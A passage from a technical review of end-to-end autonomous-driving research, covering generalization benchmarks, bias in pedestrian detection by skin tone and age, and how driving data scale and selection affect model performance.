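| BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

The improvement probably occurs because general image collections include roads at night and in snow, so the features a model learns for a road vary less with light and season than the raw pixels do.

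BLIP-2 has a small lead, but it needs 2.4 seconds for each decision. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 33 m in that time, compared with about half a metre in the time DINO needs. The simulator evidently paused for each decision, since BLIP-2 could otherwise have made only about three in a seven-second drive. Its success rate therefore doesn't reflect this delay.

When the transformer was given the last 16 frames instead of one, its average success in unfamiliar conditions fell from 57.2% to 49.2%, and it scored only 61% in familiar conditions. A sequence of frames reveals the car's own motion, from which driving models are known to learn shortcuts, but Mallak and Maalouf did not test whether this caused the poor results.

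### What the training drives contained

Average success in unfamiliar conditions was 45.4% with five recorded training drives from spring, 52.4% with five from summer and 57.2% with 14 from summer. The change of season therefore accounts for 7.0 points of the 11.8-point gain, and the extra drives for 4.8. A single autumn drive gave 51.5%, better than five spring drives. These comparisons are approximate, because which test conditions count as unfamiliar depends on what each model trained on.

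A model trained on five drives on snowy winter days averaged 50.9%, but 98.0% when only one factor changed. The higher score may come mostly from the mild switch between snowy days with cars and snowy days with animals, the only winter conditions in Mallak and Maalouf's list of tests for another model. Their conclusion that hard winter conditions prepare a model well for isolated changes may therefore be too strong.

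Adding rural nights to the training data helped the model where it had been weakest. With BLIP-2 features, success in the city by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though the training data still included no city scenes. Success fell slightly elsewhere, from 100% to 98.3% in the original conditions and from 99.3% to 96.5% on spring days with animals.

Adding daytime city scenes as a third training condition raised success in the rainy city from 78.7% to 93.1%, but lowered success on snowy rural days from 99.4% to 94.1%. With 100 short drives per condition, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

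### Pairs of routes that differ in one respect

VISTA's recordings make it hard to change the light without also changing the street. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic. The first is either an ordinary stretch of road or a standard CARLA scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The second adds or alters one thing, for example by replacing the pedestrian with a zebra. The routes average 219 m, and the altered ones cover 17 new kinds of scenario.

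Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and measured their success rate, which is the share of routes that a model completes in time and without an infraction.

| Model | Input | Unaltered routes | Altered routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
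| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The last column divides the loss by the original success rate. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on another driving model, gives the formula as

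$$100 \times \frac{M_{\text{gen}} - M_{\text{ID}}}{M_{\text{ID}}}$$

where $M_{\text{ID}}$ is the score on the unaltered routes and $M_{\text{gen}}$ the score on the altered ones. TransFuser++, for instance, lost 17.4 percentage points, or 22.2% of its original success rate. The seven learned models lost 22.8% on average, which corresponds to a fall from 63% of routes to 48%.

PlanT had the highest success rate of the learned models on the unaltered routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the altered ones. SimLingo likewise dropped from well ahead of HiP-AD to slightly behind it. In both pairs, results on familiar scenarios therefore did not predict which model would do better on unfamiliar ones.

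The rule-based program lost just 1.8%, but it has the simulator's exact data, and Gerstenecker and colleagues built it by extending an existing expert program specifically to handle the new scenarios. Its result is therefore not evidence that rules cope better with surprises, but it shows that the altered routes can be driven safely, so impossible tests don't explain the learned models' failures.

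### Four kinds of alteration

Gerstenecker and colleagues group the scenarios by what the car should do. The table shows the average change in score for the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT). The score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and the driving score, so it is low if either is low. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

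| Category | Example | Correct response | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A construction site beside the car's lane | Drive on normally | −4% |
| Visual, longitudinal | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | Slow down or stop | −7% |
| Visual, lateral | Unfamiliar objects block the lane | Steer around them | −34% |
| Behaviour | A truck blocks the whole road | Stop and wait | −54% |

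The categories differ in how much they add to the unaltered route. A lateral scenario usually replaces a familiar obstacle with an unfamiliar one, so the loss measures the effect of the new obstacle. In the behaviour category, a blocked road is compared with an empty one, so the loss also includes the difficulty of dealing with any obstacle there, familiar or not.

The most encouraging results came from scenarios that required slowing down for something unfamiliar. Snow, stickers or other material covering part of a stop sign did not affect three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%, but it still recognized the signs and stopped, only too far from the line.

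HiP-AD and TransFuser++ failed more often on animals that looked less like people. They were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. HiP-AD sometimes drew a pedestrian box around an animal's legs. Years earlier, Codevilla and colleagues had noticed a similar bias towards common car models and colours.

Collisions also increased when a familiar maneuver came from a different type of vehicle. In standard CARLA scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way. When an ordinary car did the same, SimLingo and PlanT collided with it more often.

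### Blocked roads and a printed wall

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales cover the entire road. The car must stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear. The models' training data contained only obstacles that a car could pass, so it had no examples of this response.

TransFuser++ had the smallest loss, 26.7%, but still failed to stop reliably. In one example, it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed, because it had not learned what to do about an obstacle it couldn't pass. Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap between perception and braking in Alpamayo.

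In the wall scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and in four out of five cases it carries a full-size photograph of a road. All four models scored about 100 on the empty road and zero with the wall in place. SimLingo adjusted its plan to the road in the photograph and identified a car there. At a brick wall, it tried to change lanes and crashed.

The photograph can't be the whole explanation, because PlanT also failed and it does not use camera images. TransFuser++ failed too, although a printed picture does not affect its lidar.

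In another behaviour scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane, and the car should follow them slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo collided in 87% of these cases. It often described itself as following a car or cyclist that was not there, presumably because its training data linked following with vehicles.

### Why exact object positions were not enough

Although PlanT receives the true position of each object, its success rate fell more than any other model's, and its score on blocked roads dropped by 69.5%. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the exact sizes and locations of objects in the training scenarios.

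In standard CARLA, a construction site always comes with a large warning sign and a row of traffic cones, and the expert always changes lanes to pass it. A planner can therefore rely on the cones alone as a cue to change lanes.

When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left only the warning sign in the road, PlanT's score fell from 100 to zero. PlanT also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, although there was room to pass, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone normally would. A planner that is given the exact position of every object still has to learn which positions matter.

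TransFuser++ depended on a different cue. Its score at construction sites was only 33, and it fell to zero without the main warning sign. The score of SimLingo, which has no lidar, fell only from 76 to 56. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the particular pattern of lidar points that the sign produces.

Large obstacles missing from the training data were among the hardest to avoid. Scores in these scenarios ranged from 11 for HiP-AD to 23 for TransFuser++, even though cameras and lidar both showed the objects clearly. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's own objects, so an unfamiliar graphics style is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores.

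Parked cars at odd angles caused a milder version of the problem. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted the angle at which cars usually park in CARLA, regardless of the actual angle. TransFuser++ sometimes still passed the car safely because the required path was not very different.

SimLingo builds on a network pretrained on images and text, yet it lost 30.6% of its success rate. But pretrained features were very effective in Mallak and Maalouf's tests in VISTA. The difference may come from the tasks. In VISTA, the car mostly had to follow a road that looked different, and general image features help with that. On a blocked road, the car had to do something that no demonstration contained.

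### What the simulators leave out

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not expect their figures to apply directly to real roads, because CARLA's images and traffic are only partly realistic. They argue that a model should at least be robust in a simulator before anyone trusts it on the road. VISTA's images are more realistic, but its drives are too short to test much beyond staying on the road.

Neither experiment measures how often a model would fail in normal use. The designers chose the situations because they were unusual, and gave a road closed by hay bales as much attention as a car parked at an odd angle. The models also learned from CARLA's limited set of scenarios, so the same kind of network trained on recordings of millions of road closures might perform quite differently.

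### Skin tone and the precision of the boxes

CARLA's pedestrians come from a small set of computer-generated figures. Researchers need street images labeled by age and skin tone to test whether detectors miss some real people more often than others, but few driving datasets have these labels.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) grouped people in BDD100K, a collection of American street images, by skin tone. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification with six skin types, and compared lighter skin (types 1 to 3) with darker skin (types 4 to 6). To make the labels reliable, it included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. In the training images, lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by 2,724 to 789, or about 3.5 to 1.

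One study tested eight detectors and scored them by average precision. The gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people depended on how closely a detector's box had to match the labelled one. When a 50% overlap was enough, the average scores were 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 75%, they were 67.1% and 55.9%.

A box that misses the lowest 30% of a person but is otherwise correct overlaps the true box by 70%, so it passes the first test and fails the second. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. The first result matters more for a car that only has to detect a pedestrian ahead.

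Wilson and colleagues looked for causes of the gap under the stricter test. The gap remained when they excluded partly hidden people, with scores of 74.6% for lighter-skinned people and 62.1% for darker-skinned people. It also remained by day for a detector trained on BDD100K. At night, detection scores were higher for darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them.

The eight detectors were trained on MS COCO, a general image collection, so the scarcity of darker-skinned people in BDD100K cannot explain their results, though MS COCO may have its own imbalance. For the detector trained on BDD100K, Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people. This raised the detector's score for darker-skinned people from 53.5% to 58.3%, but its score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8% to 63.4%, so the gap shrank by only about one point.

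All these comparisons use 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the score for the darker-skinned group could be off by as much as 17 points, which is more than the gap between the two groups. Confirming a gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

### A finding that changed between versions

A larger study received wide attention in 2023. The King's College London press release about its first version, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reports that detection accuracy was almost 20% higher for adults than for children and just over 7.5% higher for lighter-skinned than for darker-skinned people. According to the release, a major cause is that training images include more light-skinned people.

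The skin-tone gap disappeared in later versions of the paper by Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested planners without cameras.) The table gives the average share of pedestrians the detectors missed, as reported in the revised version. Figures are comparable only within each pair, because not all the images have labels for skin tone.

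| Pedestrians | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Overall, the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often than darker-skinned people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individually, three of the detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points.

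This result agrees with Wilson and colleagues' more lenient test, which required the same 50% overlap. Li and colleagues' skin-tone labels cover the 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people that Wilson and colleagues had labelled in the BDD100K training images. The current evidence therefore gives little reason to think that these detectors miss darker-skinned people more often, although they may draw less precise boxes around them.

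The detectors missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults. Gender made almost no difference by day, but at night the miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

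### Scarcity, small size and poor light

By day, the detectors missed children 22.5 percentage points more often than adults, so poor light does not explain the gap. At night the gap widened to 25.5 points, although the ratio between the two miss rates fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The detectors missed 37.7% of adults at night and 41.3% of children by day, so darkness raised the miss rate about as much as being a child did. Rain raised the miss rate for both age groups by about 11 points and left the gap almost unchanged.

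Small size is a more convincing explanation. A one-metre-tall child at 50 m looks as tall in an image as a 1.75 m adult at about 88 m, and so is about as hard to make out. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a dataset of thermal images, calculates that a one-metre-tall child at 50 m is only 16.5 pixels tall with one thermal camera and 23.3 with another. It gives 50 m as the minimum distance at which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian to brake in time.

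Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children tended to be small, as did those around undetected pedestrians. This is consistent with children being harder to detect because they look smaller, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not compare children with adults who looked equally tall in the image. They also labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so their figures leave out distant children and those half hidden behind parked cars.

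*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used the CARLA simulator to compare how well pedestrians in similar clothes were detected, with one type of pedestrian and one type of weather in each test. Detection generally worsened as fog thickened, and small pedestrians, such as children, were always harder to detect. Gender and skin tone had little effect, but the pedestrians were fully clothed, so only their faces and hands showed any skin.

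Scarcity is harder to assess because many datasets lack the labels needed for a count. In Li and colleagues' data, children make up only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, or 2.9%. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) reports that PIE and JAAD, two widely used collections of pedestrian videos, have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) says that traditional datasets often fail to represent young pedestrians across different conditions.

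Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance affected their findings by removing up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap remained. But this changed only the test data, and a detector's behaviour depends on its training data. To measure the effect of having few children in the training data, researchers would have to train the same detector with different numbers of children, then compare how well it detects children and adults of equal height in pixels.

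Pedestrians can be hard to detect even in common poses and from common angles. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, although straight elbows made up 75% of the sample. They also did worse with people seen from the side, who were slightly more common than people seen from behind. If the detectors' training data had a similar mix, a shortage of examples cannot explain these results. A person seen from the side, with arms down and legs together, has a narrow outline that may be easy to confuse with a post.

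That weakness matters because people crossing the road usually appear from the side. Hidden legs also made people harder to detect, and a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child. ALFNet's miss rate was about 30 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden and about 15 points higher when a shoulder was hidden. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight detectors, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about nine points.

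*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that cars driven by language models can adopt human drivers' biases about which pedestrians to yield to. A car with such a bias could detect two pedestrians equally well and still yield to only one.

The miss rates above come from single camera images, but a robotaxi has more data to use. *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*, from Biometric Update, quotes Waymo objecting to the 2023 study on the grounds that Waymo's cars do not rely on camera images alone. Lidar works in the dark, so it should reduce the effect of poor light. It helps less with size, since a small body also returns fewer laser points. A car also takes many images a second, so it may detect a person in one image after missing them in the last. But a child who is too small or too dark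 to detect in one image will probably look much the same in the next.

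## Does more driving data help, or must it be more varied?

More driving data usually improves a learned driving model, but each further improvement takes more data than the last. Adding examples of situations the model handles badly can achieve the same improvement with far fewer recordings. Researchers mainly disagree about whether more data alone keeps making a model safer once it drives in a closed loop. The results of two of the largest studies conflict, partly because the studies scaled up different things and counted different failures.

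### What a power law predicts

Researchers often describe the effect of dataset size with a power law:

$$E = aX^{-b}$$

Here $E$ is the model's error, $X$ is the amount of data, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to measurements. Under this law, doubling the data cuts the error by the same percentage however much data the model already has. The law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

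*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by Yupeng Zheng and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, fits such a law to ONE-Drive, the paper's 30,000-hour dataset. The researchers trained the same network on sets of between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations. They then measured how far its planned paths were from the human driver's in 1,300 test scenes. The best fit was

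$$Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

where $Y$ is the average path error on a normalized scale. Doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-0.188}$, or 0.88, a cut of about 12%. Halving the error takes $2^{1/0.188}$, or about 40 times as much data. Starting from 30,000 hours, that would be 1.2 million hours.

The correlation between the logarithms of the amount of data and the error was −0.963, but it comes from only a handful of dataset sizes, and other curves could fit those points about as well. A pure power law also implies that enough data would bring the error down to zero. That can't be right when error is measured against one human's path, because another good driver would have taken a slightly different one. Many researchers therefore add a constant to the formula to represent the error that no amount of data removes.

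### Closed-loop scores that level off

Zheng and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests of their models in 100 scenes that they rebuilt from recordings so that the simulated cameras could move. The total score weights safety and efficiency at 25% each, traffic rules at 20%, and comfort and navigation at 15% each.

Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. Compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to causal confusion and other limits of imitation. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They conclude that closed-loop performance does not follow the power law and that further gains in safety may depend more on the mix of data than on its amount.

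However, slower growth in a score does not rule out a power law. Suppose a model fails in 40% of scenes after 10,000 demonstrations, and its failures then fall as a power law with the same exponent, 0.188. It would fail in 23% of scenes after 200,000 demonstrations and 13% after 4 million, so the first twentyfold increase in data would raise its success rate by 17 points and the second by only 10. Zheng and colleagues plot open-loop error on a logarithmic axis and closed-loop scores on an ordinary one, which makes the two results look more different than they may be. They also acknowledge that the two tests use different scenes.

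### More examples of two rare situations

To test how the mix of situations in the training data affects performance, Zheng and colleagues divided 2 million demonstrations into 23 types of situation and picked two that their model handled poorly. From their labels, these appear to be a lane change towards a side road and a move from a side road onto a main road. The researchers increased the share of these two types without changing the size of the dataset, then measured the open-loop error.

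| Situation | Demonstrations of this type | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| Side road to main road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

The paper describes the two steps as doubling and quadrupling the data. It reports that the first step cut the error by 9.7% and 16.9%, and that the full increase cut it by 32.9% and 22.8%. The first step only roughly doubled the data, multiplying the examples by 1.5 in one case and 2.3 in the other. The 22.8% figure seems to be a slip, because the error values in the table give a 24.6% reduction.

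Over the full range, each doubling of a type's own examples cut its error by about 17% for the lane change and 13% for the move onto a main road, only slightly more than the 12% from doubling a whole dataset. The main advantage of adding examples of a single type is that it takes far fewer recordings. The move onto a main road makes up about 0.03% of the original data, so collecting another 1,926 examples by ordinary driving would take about 6 million demonstrations, or 45,000 hours.

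The additions replaced less than 1% of the dataset, so performance on the other 21 types probably fell only slightly, but the experiment did not measure it. It also did not test whether the extra examples made the model safer in a closed loop.

### Can a model combine situations it has seen separately?

Zheng and colleagues argue that large datasets give models combinatorial generalization, the ability to handle a new situation by combining parts of familiar ones. A model with this ability would not need to see every combination of speed, road and obstacle, which no dataset could contain.

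They tested this by removing two types from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a fast road and waiting in a queue to turn. The remaining 21 types still included fast driving, steering around obstacles at low speed, turning, and queuing at red lights. They trained models on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million demonstrations and compared the error on the two missing types with the error on similar types in the training data.

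With 50,000 demonstrations, the model did clearly worse on the types missing from its training data. The gap narrowed rapidly as the data grew. With 2 million demonstrations, the model planned better around obstacles on fast roads than in the similar situations it had trained on.

This result supports collecting more data, since the extra data contained no labelled examples of the missing situations. But the similar types may be harder, so a better score on the missing types does not prove that the model has nothing left to learn. Some examples of the missing types may also have remained in the training data under other labels, and a larger set would contain more of them. The test covers only situations made up of familiar parts, unlike the completely blocked roads in Fail2Drive.

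### Waymo's 447,000 hours

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 15 times as many hours of driving as ONE-Drive contains, all by Waymo's human safety drivers. Its model receives road lines, the state of traffic lights and the recent movements of road users from Waymo's perception system, and does not process camera images itself. It uses five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once.

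The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters and studied the effect of compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A fixed amount of compute can pay for a large model that sees few examples or a small one that sees many. At each of seven levels of compute, they looked for the division that gave the lowest error. The best number of parameters $N$ and of training examples $D$ grew with compute $C$ as

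$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples.

The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a model 50 times smaller can train on about 50 times as much data with the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need this extra data to learn less common kinds of driving, because recordings consist mostly of uninteresting driving, such as going straight.

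They have not tested this hypothesis, and they also suggest an alternative, that driving may require less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does. They cite earlier research in which the optimal model size differed between kinds of data by a factor of 10 to 100, with language needing the most parameters. A small optimal size is therefore not specific to driving or its long tail. A direct test would be to vary the share of rare manoeuvres in the training data and check whether the optimal model size changes.

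For the closed-loop tests, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained each model to follow a route and then let it drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. A model fails a scenario if it causes a collision, or if it travels much further or much less far than the human driver did. The number of failures fell as training compute increased, and a power law plus a constant fitted the results well. The researchers warn that they varied compute by a little over a factor of 100, which is too small a range to establish a law.

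This measure of failure partly depends on how closely the car matches the human driver, so a car that safely waits when the human went ahead may fail. A model that predicts human driving more accurately would probably do better on this measure even if it were no better at avoiding crashes. The researchers do not report collisions separately in their scaling curve.

The 541 million training examples are also less varied than their number suggests. Consecutive examples from the same recording are each 16 seconds long and start 1.5 seconds apart, so they share about 91% of their content. Baniodeh and colleagues list this overlap as one possible reason their models' error seems to approach a floor.

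They also found that the movements of other vehicles are a readily available source of additional training data. Ten miles of this observed driving reduced the error in predicting the ego vehicle as much as two to three miles of demonstrations did. But Waymo's cars made all these observations, so the added data comes from the same streets and times of day as the demonstrations.

### Lane keeping, lane changes and turns

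*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines how more training data affects a model's performance on different manoeuvres. The researchers used an NVIDIA dataset covering more than 10 countries and repeatedly doubled the training set from 16 hours to 8,192, keeping the mix of roads, light and weather nearly the same at every size. They also used a geographic split.

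The model plans three seconds ahead from one front camera and the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. The next table gives the average distance between the planned and actual positions after three seconds, and how much that distance falls from its level at 16 hours of data, according to the fitted curves.

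| Manoeuvre | Error with 8,192 hours | Reduction since 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 0.88 m | 42% |
| Lane change | 1.54 m | 32% |
| Turn | 1.73 m | 41% |

Lane changes improved least. They may be harder to predict, or the model may have had too few examples, since even the largest dataset contains only about 250 hours of lane changes, compared with 7,500 hours of lane keeping. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the mix of manoeuvres never changed. Turns improved steadily for longer than the other manoeuvres, but they too showed signs of levelling off at the end.

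Naumann and colleagues estimate that cutting overall error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, a 3% cut about 29,000, and a 5% cut about 273,000. According to their formula, even an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would remove only about 7% of the remaining error. When they used such formulas to predict results they already had, the forecasts were usually too optimistic. One formula predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach an accuracy that took 8,192.

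Part of this limit came from the network's size. A version with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million matched the smaller model's 8,192-hour result with only about 3,000 hours of data, or 63% less. For lane changes, it needed 78% less. A model that has stopped improving with more data may therefore be too small to use it.

Closed-loop performance plateaued much earlier. On two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 km once the training data reached 256 hours. Neither a larger planning module nor altered training images helped. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the car drifting into positions missing from the training data.

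### Why the large studies disagree

The three studies differ in so many ways that their closed-loop results are hard to compare.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Baniodeh and colleagues | Naumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest dataset | About 30,000 hours | 447,000 hours | 8,192 hours |
| Input | Cameras and lidar | Road lines, lights and tracked road users | Cameras |
| What grew | Data and training time | Model, data and compute | Data, for two model sizes |
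| Closed-loop test | 100 rebuilt real scenes | 30-second scenarios with other road users | Two motorway routes |
| Result | Safety gains slow down | Failures keep falling | No gain after 256 hours |

One likely reason is that the Waymo researchers enlarged the model along with the data, whereas Zheng and colleagues used one network throughout. The larger network in the NVIDIA study shows how much model size can affect open-loop error. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a similar plateau in a model with 500 million parameters. Its path error fell from 1.016 m with 100,000 video segments to 0.880 m with 500,000, but only to 0.874 m with 2 million. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the run with the largest set used each segment fewer times.

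The tasks also differ because the inputs do. Waymo's perception system first turns each street into a list of lines and road users, so the model only has to learn how people behave there. A camera model must also learn to recognize streets, and flaws in a simulator's images could limit its score no matter how much real driving it has learned from.

Baniodeh and colleagues also removed duplicates and filtered their data for interesting and diverse driving. Each extra hour of such data is likely to add more new situations than an hour of ordinary commuting, so their result supports scaling up a varied dataset but does not show what adding unfiltered data would achieve.

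*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) points to the training signal as another difference. It criticizes Zheng and colleagues for studying only models that learn from sparse examples of actions, and reports that training a model to predict how the scene will develop changes the effect of more data. This criticism is somewhat overstated, because Zheng and colleagues' network also learned to draw maps, detect objects and predict traffic. No study has changed these factors one at a time on the same data, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

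### More imitation with the same collisions

A model trained by imitation can also stop improving because it learns the wrong things about traffic. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a behaviour-cloning planner with one trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Both networks are small (1.4 million and 1.2 million parameters) and take the positions of vehicles and roads as input. The table gives the share of test drives in which each planner left the road or hit another vehicle.

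| Training scenes | Cloning: left road | Cloning: hit vehicle | Reinforcement: left road | Reinforcement: hit vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.2% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 10.7% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 20,000 | 7.7% | 6.0% | – | – |
| 80,000 | 6.5% | 7.3% | – | – |

The cloned planner's performance levelled off near 20,000 scenes, and its collision rate with 80,000 was no better than with 10,000. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so 20,000 scenes amount to 50 hours. The Waymo study used far more data and much larger models, so this result does not contradict it.

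The planner trained on 80,000 scenes hit vehicles in 7.6% of drives in scenes from its own training data, about as often as in new ones, so more scenes of the same kind would be unlikely to fix the problem. Network size does not fully explain the collisions either, since the reinforcement-learning planner was slightly smaller and did much better with an eighth of the scenes.

Jeon and colleagues then examined what the planners had learned about other vehicles. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a vehicle's future position from the network's internal values. If the probe predicts better from these values than from the raw input, the network has made useful information about that vehicle easier to extract.

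With more training data, the cloned planner got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. Before collisions, the signal for the dangerous vehicle became strong only in the last second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 m in that time, which is roughly its braking distance on a dry road, excluding any reaction time.

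Both planners left the road more often when all other vehicles were removed from the simulation, even though this should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to use traffic as a cue for where to drive. More data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. By contrast, in Codevilla and colleagues' single CARLA town, 10 hours of driving often produced a better model than 100.

### Choosing the recordings

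Several experiments have compared selected data with the same amount of randomly chosen data. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) started with a planner trained on 1,000 ten-second clips from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They then added 4,000 clips, chosen in different ways from a pool of 31,539, and scored the planners from 0 to 100 using NAVSIMv2's measure.

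| How the 4,000 clips were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| No clips added | 72.0 |
| Those the model was least certain about | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| To be as different from each other as possible | 83.6 |
| By predicted benefit (MOSAIC) | 84.3 |

MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, estimates from small trial runs how much the score will rise with $n$ more clips from each city $i$:

$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

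The constant $a_i$ is the largest gain possible from city $i$'s clips, and $\tau_i$ determines how quickly that gain levels off as clips are added. MOSAIC takes each new clip from the city with the largest expected improvement. It drew first from Boston and Singapore, then from Pittsburgh, and last from Las Vegas, because clips from Las Vegas brought the smallest gains. About 720 clips chosen this way were as useful as 4,000 chosen at random.

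Choosing clips for variety alone achieved most of this benefit. The poor result for uncertain clips suggests that unusual or difficult recordings are not always good training data. A model may be uncertain because a clip shows something it needs to learn, or because several actions would be reasonable.

These scores may overstate how much variety helps on roads the planner has never seen. The test scenes come from the same four cities as the training clips, and Poh and colleagues found that most NAVSIM test scenes lie within a few metres of a training scene. Clips from more streets could therefore help partly because the planner memorizes more of the test locations.

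The value of a recording also depends on the model that learns from it. *PAD* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) estimated how each simulated demonstration would affect a particular planner. Adding the quarter of the pool estimated to be most useful to real data raised the planner's score from 84.8 to 88.3. Adding the whole pool raised it only to 85.5, and adding a random quarter raised it to 85.7. On a harder test, the whole pool helped more than a random quarter (31.3 against 29.2), but the selected quarter still scored highest, at 32.9. The same demonstrations ranked very differently for different planners, so rarity alone cannot determine which data to collect.

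Targeted data can matter even more when a model is adapted to a new task. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (Das, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2026) adapted Alpamayo-1.5, a model for passenger cars, to heavy lorries near roadworks and accidents. Training on 229 recordings of such situations cut the model's average path error over 6.4 seconds from 2.64 m to 1.17 m, while training on 14,891 recordings of general lorry driving cut it to 1.29 m. When the two sets were the same size, the error was 19% to 26% lower with the targeted one.

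The general data had one advantage. When the model produced 16 possible paths and the researchers counted only the best, its error was 0.66 m after general training and 0.70 m after targeted training. The broader data may have given it a better range of paths. The test used only 26 situations, all of the kinds covered by the targeted recordings, so it does not show how the model would perform in other hazards after targeted training.

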